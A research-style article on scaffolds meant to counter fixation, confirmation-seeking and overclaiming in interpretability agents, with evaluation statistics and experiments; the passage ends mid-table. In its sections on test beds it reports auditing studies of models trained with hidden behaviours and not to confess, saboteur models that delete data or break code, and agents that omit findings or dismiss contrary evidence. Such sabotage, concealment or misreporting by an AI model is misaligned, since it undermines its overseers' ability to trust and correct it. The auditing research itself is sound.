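# Scaffolds that counter reasoning biases in AI agents doing interpretability research

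## Interpretability agents and the three errors the remedies address

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs, including which internal parts are involved and what each contributes. People have done most of it by hand. A researcher records a model's internal activity as it processes text, guesses what one part does, designs an experiment to test the guess, and revises it if the result contradicts it. This takes skilled people a long time. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) describe human expertise as the bottleneck in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, and they are one of several groups that now give this work to a language model.

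An interpretability agent is a language model with tools that plans and runs experiments on another model, the target model, to explain how the target works. The language model that drives the agent is the backbone. The scaffold is the set of prompts, code, tools and helper agents around the backbone that shape how it investigates. Interpretability agents can settle on one idea too early, look mainly for evidence that supports it, and claim more than their experiments show. A scaffold can counter these errors during the investigation, for instance by blocking any conclusion until the agent has run a certain kind of test.

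### What the agent examines, and with what tools

The target model is usually a transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that attention heads mainly move information between token positions, while an MLP transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers read.

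A component is a part of the target model, such as an attention head or an MLP layer. A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. A standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. After A B C A B, it predicts C. In the two-layer model where researchers first described it, a previous-token head writes information about each token into the next position, so the position of C contains information about the B before it. When the model reaches the second B, another head, the induction head, uses that information to locate and retrieve C.

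A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an output) that researchers interpret as representing one concept. Directions are often better than single neurons for isolating a concept, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts.

Some of the agent's tools only observe the model. An attention pattern shows how one head, at one token position, divides its attention among the positions it can read. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an intermediate internal state, giving the next-token probabilities the model would produce if processing stopped there.

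Other tools intervene. Ablation removes a component's output, or replaces it with an average, to see what changes. Activation patching replaces the component's output on one prompt with its output on another, to test its causal role. If M is a score of the model's answer, such as the probability of the correct next token, then

effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the replaced output).

A positive effect means the component supported the correct answer, and a negative effect means it suppressed that answer. An effect of zero is ambiguous, because the component may have no influence or the two prompts may happen to carry the same relevant information. Haklay and colleagues therefore instruct their agent to use several different replacement prompts.

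### The investigation loop

The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1. It receives 20 prompts that elicit a particular behaviour, one component of a circuit that researchers have already located, and the token position of interest. It also starts with attention patterns and logit-lens readings for ten of the prompts. In each round, it analyses the latest results, writes down three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and proposes experiments with a stated purpose for each. Separate code runs the experiments and returns the results, and the agent revises its hypotheses. When it considers a hypothesis proven, it stops and returns a short explanation with the main evidence. Each component took an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls.

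In one published run, an agent investigated head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, a much-studied language model. The prompts were unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". On the first three prompts, the head put attention weights of 0.81 to 0.87 from the final "to" onto the person who was not giving. The agent listed five possible explanations, including that the head picks out recipients, that it picks out whoever is not acting, and that it simply picks out names early in the sentence. It then designed tests that could distinguish some of these explanations, using other verbs, the names in reverse order, and three people instead of two.

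That is respectable work, but the final text is less rigorous. It reports a measured effect (ablation lowered the probability of the correct name by 0.08 to 0.16) and adds that the head's specialisation makes "evolutionary sense" given how people interact. None of the agent's tools could test why the head came to exist.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents HyVE, an agent that splits the loop into separate stages for observation, hypothesis and validation. The validation stage must include an intervention. If the result refutes the hypothesis, HyVE proposes another, taking the refuted one into account.

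In one case, the target model was a small transformer that outputs, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". HyVE found that one MLP's output differed sharply between "x" and other tokens (a distance of 2.65, compared with 0.04 to 0.07 among the other tokens) and hypothesised that the MLP detects "x". It then patched the MLP's output from a different token into an "x" position, and did the reverse. The model's output moved 97% of the way in one direction and 99% in the other, almost as if the token had changed. The explanation matched the ground truth, which Khan and colleagues knew because the target model came from a known program.

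### How the three errors enter

In an invented example, an agent receives an attention head from an early layer and ten short prompts that share one template, such as "At the station, Maria waited" and "In the garden, Peter slept". It reads the attention pattern at the last word and finds that, on all ten prompts, the largest weight falls on the token just before it. The agent concludes that this is a previous-token head, whose function is to pass information about each token to the next position.

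The conclusion may be true, since heads like that exist, but the ten readings also fit other explanations. The head may attend to the most recent name, which in this template is always one token back. It may attend to the previous token in short sentences and do something else in longer ones. Or it may attend to the previous token, but its output doesn't affect the model's predictions.

Human researchers run the same risk. A published analysis had labelled head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M, another small language model, as a previous-token head. Haklay and colleagues noticed that their agent's experiments did not consistently support this label, so they checked the head on 150 passages of general text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may still be fair for the sentences in the original study, but it is too broad as a description of the head in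 general.

**Fixation** is staying with an early hypothesis without exploring others. It starts at the hypothesis step and can recur at revision, when the agent explains away a contrary result. In the invented case, the agent writes "previous-token head" after its first reading and never considers a hypothesis about names. Anthropic has reported agents that fixate on early hypotheses.

Naming an alternative explanation is not always enough, because an agent can still dismiss it without good reason. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) documents a case from outside interpretability, in which an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro claimed to have refuted a hypothesis about classification accuracy because no classifier passed 85% on data the agent had generated. In its write-up, the agent considered whether the generated data might be harder than real data, called this plausible, and then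 dismissed it with three irrelevant arguments. The agent kept its claim even though an earlier version of the same data, with a stronger signal, had given 100% accuracy, which was evidence that the difficulty of the data was the right explanation.

**Confirmation-seeking** occurs at the experiment step, when the agent chooses tests that it expects its current hypothesis to pass. Suppose the agent in the invented case writes ten more sentences on the same template. The head attends to the previous token in all of them, and the tally rises from ten to twenty. The hypothesis about names predicts the same twenty results, so the new sentences don't help distinguish the two hypotheses. "At the station, Maria patiently waited" would distinguish them, because the name is two tokens before "waited".

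Weak tests like this appear in real investigations. Khan and colleagues describe an MLP that flagged spam keywords token by token. The agent hypothesised instead that the MLP detected spam by aggregating information from earlier tokens. It planned to validate this by patching the MLP's output at the spam positions and ablating one neuron, expecting performance to drop. A drop would be consistent with almost any explanation in which the MLP matters for spam detection, so the plan did not test the claim about earlier tokens. An outside observer can't tell whether a bias or simply poor design produced the plan, but the damage is the same. Human raters scored validation plans for 17 components on a scale from 0 to 2, and the averages ranged from 0.71 with Qwen-3-Coder as the backbone to 1.71 with GPT-5.4.

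**Overclaiming** is stating a conclusion more strongly or broadly than the experiments support. It is most harmful in the written explanation, though it can begin with a hypothesis that already goes beyond the observation. The agent in the invented case overclaims in three ways. It relies on an attention pattern, which shows where a head reads from but not what it writes. It never ablated the head, so it has no evidence that the model depends on that head. It also generalizes to all text from ten sentences on one template.

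Khan and colleagues saw an agent mistake correlation for causation when they ran HyVE on ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the backbone, seven of the ten descriptions were wrong, often because the agent treated a positional or logit-lens signal as evidence of a causal role. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight were correct and none was wholly wrong. One circuit is too little evidence to rank the two backbones. *You and Your Research Agent*, an account by the interpretability company Goodfire of its experience with research agents, describes a general bias toward optimism.

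These errors also compound. An agent that considers only one hypothesis has no rival to compare it with, so it tends to run tests that any plausible hypothesis would pass. When the agent then writes its explanation, twenty passes out of twenty look like strong evidence.

### What a scaffold can change

A scaffold's influence is clearest when the underlying model stays the same. Khan and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 31 circuits in both HyVE and Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent that was given the same context but no imposed workflow. Claude Code intervened causally in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it inferred the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the target model. HyVE described individual components better, but both scored 0.767 on identifying what each circuit does overall.

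Agents that worked in very different ways can therefore get similar scores for their final answers, which is one reason to separate remedies applied during the investigation from grading of the finished explanation. Barez and colleagues describe a common form of grading in which a second model reads the explanation of a feature, predicts how active the feature will be on new text, and is scored on how well its predictions track the real activations. Another form compares the agent's explanation with one that human experts published. Haklay and colleagues did this with GPT-5 as the judge, then found that Claude Opus 4.1 could recite one of the published circuits from memory, down to individual heads, so an agent could give a correct answer without drawing on its experiments.

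Grading also comes late. A grader may reject the claim about the previous-token head, but that does not make the agent write the sentence with "patiently" in it. The boundary is less clear when an agent acts on the grade as part of its loop. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) studies image classifiers, checks its conclusion against new images, and reopens the investigation if the conclusion fails to hold.

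Another approach is to retrain the backbone, changing its weights in the hope that better habits will carry over to any scaffold. This requires the means to train the model, whereas a scaffold works even on a model that researchers can reach only through a paid interface. But a scaffold does not change the backbone's habits, and the Claude Code runs suggest what may happen once the imposed workflow is removed.

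Designers often combine several remedies, which act on different steps of the loop. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a feature-explaining agent that keeps competing hypotheses and tests each one on 12 inputs that should activate the feature and 12 matched inputs that should not. The agent runs for at most a fixed number of rounds, for example five.

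| Remedy | Step it changes | Error it mainly targets |
|---|---|---|
| Required alternative hypotheses | Hypothesis | Fixation |
| Tests aimed at refutation | Choice of experiment | Confirmation-seeking |
| Preregistration: the agent records the prediction, the test and the pass criterion before it sees the result | Between choosing the experiment and reading the result | Confirmation-seeking and overclaiming |
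| Mandatory interventions and control conditions (comparison runs that show what result to expect if the hypothesis is false) | Experiment | Overclaiming |
| Critic agent: a second model instance that looks for errors in the plan, code or conclusions | Experiment, revision or written explanation | Overclaiming, and the other two if it reads the plan early enough |
| Experiment budgets and stopping rules | Decision to continue, switch or stop | Fixation |

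## How the effect of a remedy is measured

A remedy can change both how the agent investigates and whether its final explanation is right, so researchers need a separate measure for each. An outcome measure compares the explanation with the ground truth, which researchers know because they built or trained it into the target model. A process measure scores the investigation, for example by counting how often the agent tested a rival hypothesis, intervened on a component or reported a failed experiment.

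### Outcome and process

Process measures need a record of every step. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains, such as identifying unknown ions in a solution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in the agents' records with categories such as hypothesis, evidence, test and update, and the researchers counted patterns in the labelled steps. In 53% of the records, the agent stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it. In 68%, it obtained a result and carried on without using it, and it revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. None of the domains is interpretability, so the rates may differ there, but the same method of counting would work.

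*Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) uses a finer rubric for agents that must work out an unknown equation. Annotators check whether the agent changed one variable at a time, and whether each new hypothesis repeated the last one, adjusted its numbers or changed its terms. An agent that only adjusts the numbers is close to fixation. Another process measure is the ratio of incompatible tests (on cases the hypothesis rules out) to compatible tests (on cases it covers).

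An agent can follow a better process without producing a better explanation. When Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four backbone models, GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest validation plans, but only 52% of its code executions succeeded, and its component descriptions scored 0.46 out of 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote weaker plans, but 93% of its code executions succeeded, and its descriptions scored 0.58. A remedy that improved only the plans might therefore not improve the descriptions.

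The agent can also run the right experiment and misread it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained behaviours into models and had an agent look for them. One model became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agent had access to summaries that described this, but it reported flattery instead. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) argues more generally that a wrong final answer does not show where the reasoning failed. To locate the failure, an evaluator must know which alternatives were still plausible, which experiments could have separated them, and what evidence the agent saw.

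Outcome scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to the investigation, such as a lucky guess or a remembered answer. They can even penalise an agent for following its evidence. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reversed the evidence in some tasks, so that an agent relying on the data should have reversed its conclusion. It then measured how often a run that followed the reversed evidence would outscore a run that did not. The figure would be 0.5 if the scoring favoured neither kind of run. With a language model as the judge, it was 0.12, because the judge still graded against the original answer key. A remedy that made agents more faithful to their data would have looked harmful on this test.

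A write-up may leave out a failed run or misdescribe what the code does, so reading it alone isn't enough. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents an evaluator that examines an interpretability project's code and its execution along with the text. On 30 research outputs, some by people and some by agents, the evaluator raised 51 issues that human reviewers had overlooked.

### Test beds with a known answer

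Researchers can obtain ground truth by building it into a small transformer. The Tracr compiler translates a short program, such as one that counts or sorts tokens, into transformer weights, so each component's role is known from the program. Compiled weights look unnatural, so the models in the InterpBench collection were retrained until their weights and activations resembled those of ordinary transformers, while the same components kept the same roles. Khan and colleagues drew their 84 target models from this collection. The circuits in these models are smaller and tidier than most of those in a naturally trained language model, so an agent's success on them is weak evidence that it would succeed on a large one.

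Another approach is to train a secret into a full-sized model, as Anthropic did for a human auditing game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Sheshadri and colleagues extended the idea to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They chose 14 behaviours, including a hidden loyalty to one country's interests and a habit of inventing citations. For each behaviour they made four models, combining two ways of instilling it with two ways of training the model not to confess. The answer key contains only the behaviour, with no information about components, so an agent can score well without understanding any mechanism.

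The way the secret was put into the model strongly affects how often the agent succeeds, and a remedy that helps on one type of target may do nothing on another. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of target and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve added tools than with ordinary chat access.

The scoring rule in AuditBench also does not penalise wrong predictions. The agent submits ten predictions, and the run counts as a success if any of them matches the trained behaviour. A remedy against overclaiming could therefore cut the number of false accusations from nine to one without changing the score.

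Including benign models, which have nothing hidden in them, among the targets lets researchers count how often the agent reports a problem that isn't there. This matters for any remedy that makes an agent more suspicious, because such an agent may find more real faults but also report more false ones. AuditBench describes a tool that steers the target model toward honesty. Models steered this way often claimed misalignment they did not have, which led the agent to pursue false leads. Overall success fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

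*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit at Anthropic that included benign models. The researchers started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had added knowledge of the company's internal work. They used it to train three saboteurs that would sometimes delete data or break code when working for Anthropic, but were not trained to evade an audit. The two benign models were the starting version and a copy trained further on documents about how Claude should behave.

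An automated auditing agent tested all five models, using about 700 starting instructions and producing about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who did not know which models were saboteurs, then had two hours to study the results. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models, so he classified all five correctly.

The agent's own reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always noted the other two's sabotage in its summaries of individual transcripts, but it left this out of the overall report, and many milder oddities obscured it in the averages. Bowman found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour, so the agent and Bowman share credit for the success.

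The evidence on false alarms is weak, because zero false alarms on two benign models is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 78%. "Below 50%" also falls well short of clearing a model, although these benign models were harder to clear because they behaved worse than the Claude models that Anthropic releases. The audit didn't compare scaffolds, so it offers a way to test remedies but no evidence that any particular one works.

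Circuit research can use the same design by giving the agent some components that do nothing important. Khan and colleagues did this in their study of addition in Llama-3-8B. Some of the ten components looked relevant under the logit lens but had little effect under intervention. An agent raises a false alarm each time it assigns one of these an important role.

### Replicating published circuits

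Naturally trained models usually have no built-in answer to check an agent's findings against, so researchers compare the findings with what human experts have published. Haklay and colleagues tested how far this comparison can be trusted. Their Claude Opus 4.1 agent already worked under mild versions of three remedies. Its prompt required several hypotheses in every round, told it to design experiments that refine or falsify them, and made activation patching, a type of intervention, mandatory.

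The agent explained the components of six published circuits, one component at a time. Claude then grouped components with similar roles, as the human researchers had done.

| Task | What the target model must supply | Target model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | The name of the person receiving something | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
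| IOI | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | An end year later than the start year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Acronyms | The third letter of an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | The colour of a named object | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | The object in a named box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The judge, GPT-5, read each explanation and picked the published description that fitted best. One score was the share of components whose explanations GPT-5 matched to the right group. Another applied the same test to the descriptions of whole groups. A third compared the agent's grouping directly with the published one, without using a judge.

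The matching is lenient. In the greater-than circuit, all four MLPs belong to one published group and all eight heads to the other, so a component's type is enough to identify its group. A judge that picks the best fit also has no reason to mark down an explanation for an extra claim that the experiments didn't support.

The comparison system was a single call to the same backbone model. It received a fixed batch of results for each component (attention patterns, logit-lens readings and patching with ten randomly chosen replacement prompts) and wrote an explanation in one pass, without running further experiments. It did about as well as the agent. Both came fairly close to the experts, but neither matched them consistently.

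The tie does not show that the remedies in the prompt failed. The agent had tested its ideas beyond the original examples, but the score could not measure that work. The backbone model also already contained information about at least one of the circuits, which may also explain the tie.

Claude Opus 4.1 recited the IOI circuit from memory and gave 16 of the 18 heads their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. The agent's work had shown no sign of this: Claude never mentioned recognising the task, most of its explanations avoided the published terms, and its answers still contained mistakes. When asked about the entity-tracking circuit, it said it did not know it, then sketched a mechanism broadly like the published one. Because so few circuits are well studied, an agent can get much of an answer right by making an informed guess.

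The next test asked whether the systems used their experimental results at all. The researchers mixed each result with a randomly shuffled copy of itself:

reported result = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled.

At α = 0 the system receives the true results, and at α = 1 it receives only the shuffled copy. Accuracy on the IOI circuit fell substantially once α passed 0.7, for both the agent and the one-shot system. It would hardly have changed if they had relied only on memory, so the results did affect their answers.

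Below that level accuracy barely changed, which is harder to interpret. Suppose a head puts 0.85 of its attention on the correct name. At α = 0.7 that name keeps a weight of about 0.26, while some random word gets about 0.60, so a single prompt would be misleading. But if the shuffle differs from prompt to prompt, only the peak on the correct name recurs, and a system comparing ten prompts could still find the pattern. Accuracy would also stay flat if the system were recalling the answer from memory. The experiment rules out pure recitation but doesn't show how much recall helped.

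Hiding familiar names is a cleaner check where the task allows it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* replaced every gene name in ten tasks with a meaningless code. Accuracy without data dropped toward chance, while accuracy with data hardly changed. With the names hidden, the same agents followed reversed evidence, which they had often ignored when they could see the names.

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a score that needs no published answer. If two attention heads have the same function, swapping their weights should leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. They swapped the weights that control where a head attends and, separately, the weights that control what it outputs. They then measured how much each swap shifted the next-token probabilities and averaged the two shifts to get the distance between the heads.

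The silhouette score measures how well a grouping puts nearby heads together. For each head, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), which ranges from −1 to 1, and the grouping's score is the average over all heads. Across five tasks, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's average scores ranged from −0.13 to 0.07, and the one-shot system's from −0.09 to 0.02.

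The score agreed with the published groupings on four of the five tasks but showed almost no relation to them on the fifth, IOI in Pythia-160M. Memorised terminology can't raise the score directly, though a remembered grouping still could. The score depends only on which heads are grouped together, so it doesn't detect overclaiming in the text, and a correct group scores the same whether its description is accurate or absurd.

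Results also varied widely between runs. For each task, the researchers ran the component analysis three times and the grouping five times per analysis. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the agent's silhouette score was 0.03 ± 0.09 and the one-shot system's was −0.08 ± 0.13. If those spreads are standard deviations and the scores are roughly normal, comparing a single run of each would wrongly rank the one-shot system higher about one time in four.

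### A fair trial of one remedy

The agent and the one-shot system differed in the number of experiments, who designed them, the chance to revise, and the required hypotheses, so their tie is little evidence about the effect of any one of these. A fair trial compares the same agent with and without the remedy and keeps everything else fixed.

The backbone must stay the same because it can affect results much more than the scaffold does. In Ríos-García and colleagues' statistical model of their results, the backbone's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the scaffold for 1.5%. They conclude that scaffold engineering alone cannot repair the failures they saw. The 1.5% figure is not enough to support that conclusion, because they compared only two general-purpose scaffolds, neither of which was a remedy for a particular reasoning error, but it is still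 a good reason not to change backbone and scaffold together.

The tools and the compute must also stay the same. A critic agent uses tokens, so the version without a critic should get an equal number for extra experiments or a second attempt. Otherwise the trial may only show that more compute helps. This is difficult even in careful studies. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent 25,000 tokens per run in every condition, but the limit excluded tool outputs. Their most successful tools used a second model to write varied prompts for the target, and the limit didn't cover that model's computation. The best of these tools raised success from 35.5% to 58.0%, but some of the gain may come from the additional computation.

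Human graders should not know which version produced an explanation. Each version also needs several runs on every task, because a single run can be misleading. AuditBench used 16 runs per target model and tool.

Then there is the number of tasks. Suppose an agent explains 65% of components correctly, and researchers want to detect a rise to 75%. They accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when none exists, and they want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. If each version gets its own separate set of tasks, the usual approximation for the number of tasks per version is

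n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.65 and 0.75,

n = 7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.1875) / 0.01 ≈ 325.

That makes 650 tasks in all. Halving the difference to five points would roughly quadruple the number.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed. Some components are easy and some are hard whichever scaffold the agent uses, and comparing the two versions' scores on each task cancels out that shared difficulty. The bracket in the formula shrinks by 2r√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)], where r is the correlation between the two versions' scores. With r = 0.5, the requirement falls from 325 tasks per version to about 163 tasks that both versions attempt. On those 163, the remedy would turn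 about 26 failures into successes and about 10 successes into failures. The remaining tasks, on which both versions succeed or both fail, contribute nothing to the difference.

The saving depends on r, which researchers have to estimate from a pilot run. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language-model evaluations, lets them simulate the effect of shared difficulty before choosing a sample size. Averaging several attempts at each task also helps by reducing random variation. In an example where task difficulty is spread evenly, Miller calculates that two attempts per task cut the variance of the average score by a third and four attempts cut it by half. More attempts in that example can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the choice of tasks also adds variance.

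Repeats of one task therefore don't count as new tasks, and components of one circuit only partly do. The six circuits above contain 143 components, but an agent that misunderstands the entity tracking circuit may get most of its 64 heads wrong for the same reason. Miller treats such related items as clusters. On one reading test, the standard error that accounted for clustering was about three times the naive one. The required sample grows with the square of the standard error, so a threefold increase requires about nine times as many tasks.

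Current test beds are small by this standard. If both versions attempt each of 84 circuits once, with the same correlation of 0.5 and a baseline of 65%, the trial has 80% power only for a rise of about 14 points or more. A remedy that adds five or ten points could easily go undetected.

Testing several remedies in one study increases the risk of a false positive. Six independent comparisons at the 5% level, with no real effects, have a 26% chance of producing at least one apparent success. Holm's procedure, which *evalci* can apply across all the comparisons, limits this risk by using stricter thresholds. With six comparisons, the smallest p-value must fall below 0.05/6, or about 0.008, the next below 0.05/5, and so on until one fails. The stricter thresholds further increase the number of tasks needed.

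## Requiring several competing hypotheses

One remedy for fixation is to make the agent write down several explanations before it tests any of them, and keep each one open until a result counts against it. *Fifty years of J. R. Platt's strong inference* recounts that the geologist T. C. Chamberlin championed this idea as "multiple working hypotheses" in an 1897 paper. John Platt developed it into a procedure called strong inference, which he published in 1964. The scientist lists alternative hypotheses, devises an experiment whose possible outcomes would each rule out at least one of them, runs it cleanly, and repeats the process with the hypotheses that remain.

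Platt could only urge other scientists to follow these steps, but a scaffold can enforce them by blocking an experiment until the agent has completed the steps before it.

### The steps, applied to one head

In ten sentences such as "At the station, Maria waited", the invented attention head from earlier put its largest weight on the token before the last word. Before running any new experiments, the agent lists three hypotheses that fit these results: the head attends to the previous token, to the most recent name, or to the previous token in short sentences and the first token in long ones. The scaffold should reject any hypothesis that contradicts the existing results, because it would only make the list longer.

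The agent then writes down what each account predicts for each experiment it is considering. In this case, each account predicts which token the last word will attend to most.

| Test sentence | Previous-token account | Recent-name account | Short/long account | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In the kitchen, Laura slept" | Laura | Laura | Laura | 0 bits |
| "At the station, Maria patiently waited" | patiently | Maria | patiently | 0.92 bits |
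| "At the station by the old harbour, long after the last train had gone, Maria patiently waited" | patiently | Maria | At | 1.58 bits |

The long sentence is the best choice because each of the three accounts predicts a different result for it. If the largest weight is on "Maria", the agent eliminates the other two. A single reading can mislead, though, so a cautious scaffold demotes a contradicted account at first and eliminates it only after similar sentences give the same result. If no account is left, the agent has to think of new ones. If several remain at the end of the run, it reports all of them.

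### How much a test can tell the agent

The last column of the table comes from a standard formula. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain the agent is about which hypothesis is true:

H = −Σ p(h) × log₂ p(h)

where p(h) is the probability of hypothesis h. For three equally likely accounts, H = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585. The expected information gain of an experiment x is the entropy before the experiment minus the average entropy after it:

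G(x) = H(before) − Σ p(y | x) × H(after y)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y.

All three accounts predict the same outcome for the sentence about Laura, so testing it leaves them as likely as before, and G = 1.585 − 1.585 = 0. Ten more sentences on that template would still give 0 bits. With "Maria patiently waited", the weight has a one-in-three chance of falling on "Maria", which leaves one account and no uncertainty, and a two-in-three chance of falling on "patiently", which leaves two accounts and 1 bit of uncertainty. The gain is 1.585 − 2/3 ≈ 0.92 bits. The long sentence leaves a single account whatever the outcome, so it gives the full 1.58 bits.

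These figures assume that each account's predictions are certain. If each account is right about the "patiently" sentence only 90% of the time, because attention heads don't behave consistently, the expected gain falls from 0.92 to about 0.48 bits. If the weight then lands on "patiently", Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the recent-name account from 33% to about 5%, which makes it unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

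The gain also depends on which accounts are on the list. A fourth account might be that the head attends to the previous token but its output doesn't affect the model's predictions. Reading attention can't distinguish this from the plain previous-token account. If all four accounts are equally likely, the agent gets 1.5 of the 2 bits it needs to identify the right one by reading attention on the long sentence, and it needs an intervention such as ablation to get the rest.

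Picking the test with the largest immediate gain doesn't always lead to the answer in the fewest tests. *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) modelled both this strategy and one that searches the tree of possible results for the sequence expected to need the fewest tests, using a small causal puzzle. That search is practical when the hypotheses are few and fully specified, which is rarely true of a component in a large model, so an agent will usually have to choose the best next test.

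### The Blicket experiments

The clearest evidence that a list of competing hypotheses can change an agent's investigation comes from the same kind of puzzle. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turns the Blicket test, a task from child psychology, into a text game. The agent finds a machine with a light and several objects, some of which are "blickets". The light turns on either when any blicket is on the machine (the OR rule) or only when all of them are (the AND rule). In up to 32 steps, the agent moves one object at a time and sees after each move whether the light is on. It then says whether each object is a blicket, and a trial counts as correct only if every answer is right.

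Eight objects have 2⁸ possible sets of blickets, and two possible rules double that to 512 hypotheses, or 9 bits of uncertainty. Each observation of the light provides at most 1 bit, so even a perfect investigator needs about nine observations.

The language models did worse with eight objects than with four, and systematically worse under AND than under OR. Prompts that asked them to reason or reflect before acting did not remove the gap. A simple program that always made the move with the highest expected information gain solved both versions perfectly in a similar number of moves, so the AND rule is not harder in itself.

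The models seem to start with a strong preference for OR. Suppose objects A and B each do nothing alone, but A and C together turn on the light. Either C is the only blicket and the rule is OR, or A and C are both blickets and the rule is AND. Testing C alone would settle it. When the models had to judge without that test, they leaned towards OR, even if earlier rounds had suggested that the machine followed AND. Human adults also lean towards OR, while four-year-olds mostly follow the evidence.

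Poor choice of tests accounts for part of the failure. Across the combinations of model, prompt and rule in the eight-object game, accuracy rose with the information gained during the trial (rank correlation 0.76) and fell slightly with the length of the model's answers (−0.30), so writing more reasoning did not make up for poor tests. GX-Chen and colleagues also gave the models the program's record of moves instead of their own. All of them improved under the AND rule, but only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score. The others still drew wrong conclusions from evidence that was enough to identify the answer.

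The study's scaffold replaces the model's uneven initial beliefs with a list of equally likely hypotheses. It repeatedly prompts the model for hypotheses, removes duplicates, and gives each of the t that remain a probability of 1/t. The entropy of this distribution is log₂ t, so each distinct hypothesis added spreads the initial probability more widely. The scaffold then repeatedly instructs the model to act so as to eliminate as many hypotheses as possible, and updates the list after each observation.

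In the eight-object game, agents that started with more distinct hypotheses explored better and answered more accurately. With enough hypotheses, their accuracy was no longer lower under the AND rule than under the OR rule. GPT-4o's exploration also became more similar under the two rules. GX-Chen and colleagues report the improvement only in graphs, so its size is hard to state.

The benefit grew with the length of the list, which is good evidence that the list mattered, and not only the instruction to eliminate hypotheses. But a longer list also takes more computation, which could explain some of the gain. The game is also unusually well suited to this method, since every possible explanation consists of a set of objects and one of two rules. Nobody can list all the possible functions of an attention head like this. If the model would almost never generate the true explanation, sampling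 from it many times may not help. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) concludes from earlier Blicket studies that none of the systems tested could revise its space of hypotheses when that space proved inadequate.

Newer backbone models may also have less of this bias to correct. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave six models a four-object version of the game without requiring them to list hypotheses. A model solved a trial if it named both the right objects and the right rule.

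| Backbone | AND trials solved, of 24 | OR trials solved, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 22 | 24 |
| gpt-5-mini | 15 | 23 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 10 | 19 |
| deepseek-reasoner | 8 | 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 | 18 |
| deepseek-chat | 1 | 11 |

Two failures are too few to show a bias in gpt-5, though the gap for the other five models is clear. A scaffold that helps GPT-4o on this game might therefore do nothing for a stronger model. The game can't show whether the stronger model would still fixate on a harder problem, such as a real circuit.

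### InterpAgent

InterpAgent, the feature-explaining agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, is built around competing explanations, though the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears. It mainly studied features in Google's Gemma-2 models. For each hypothesis, it runs 12 predicted positives and 12 matched controls through the target model, then scores the hypothesis on seven metrics.

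| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Detection F1 | How accurately a language model can use the hypothesis to pick out activating texts from a mixed set |
| Fuzzing F1 | How often a language model agrees that highlighted words in an activating text are the ones the hypothesis holds responsible |
| Surprisal AUROC | How much better the activating texts fit the hypothesis than the others do, in a language model's opinion |
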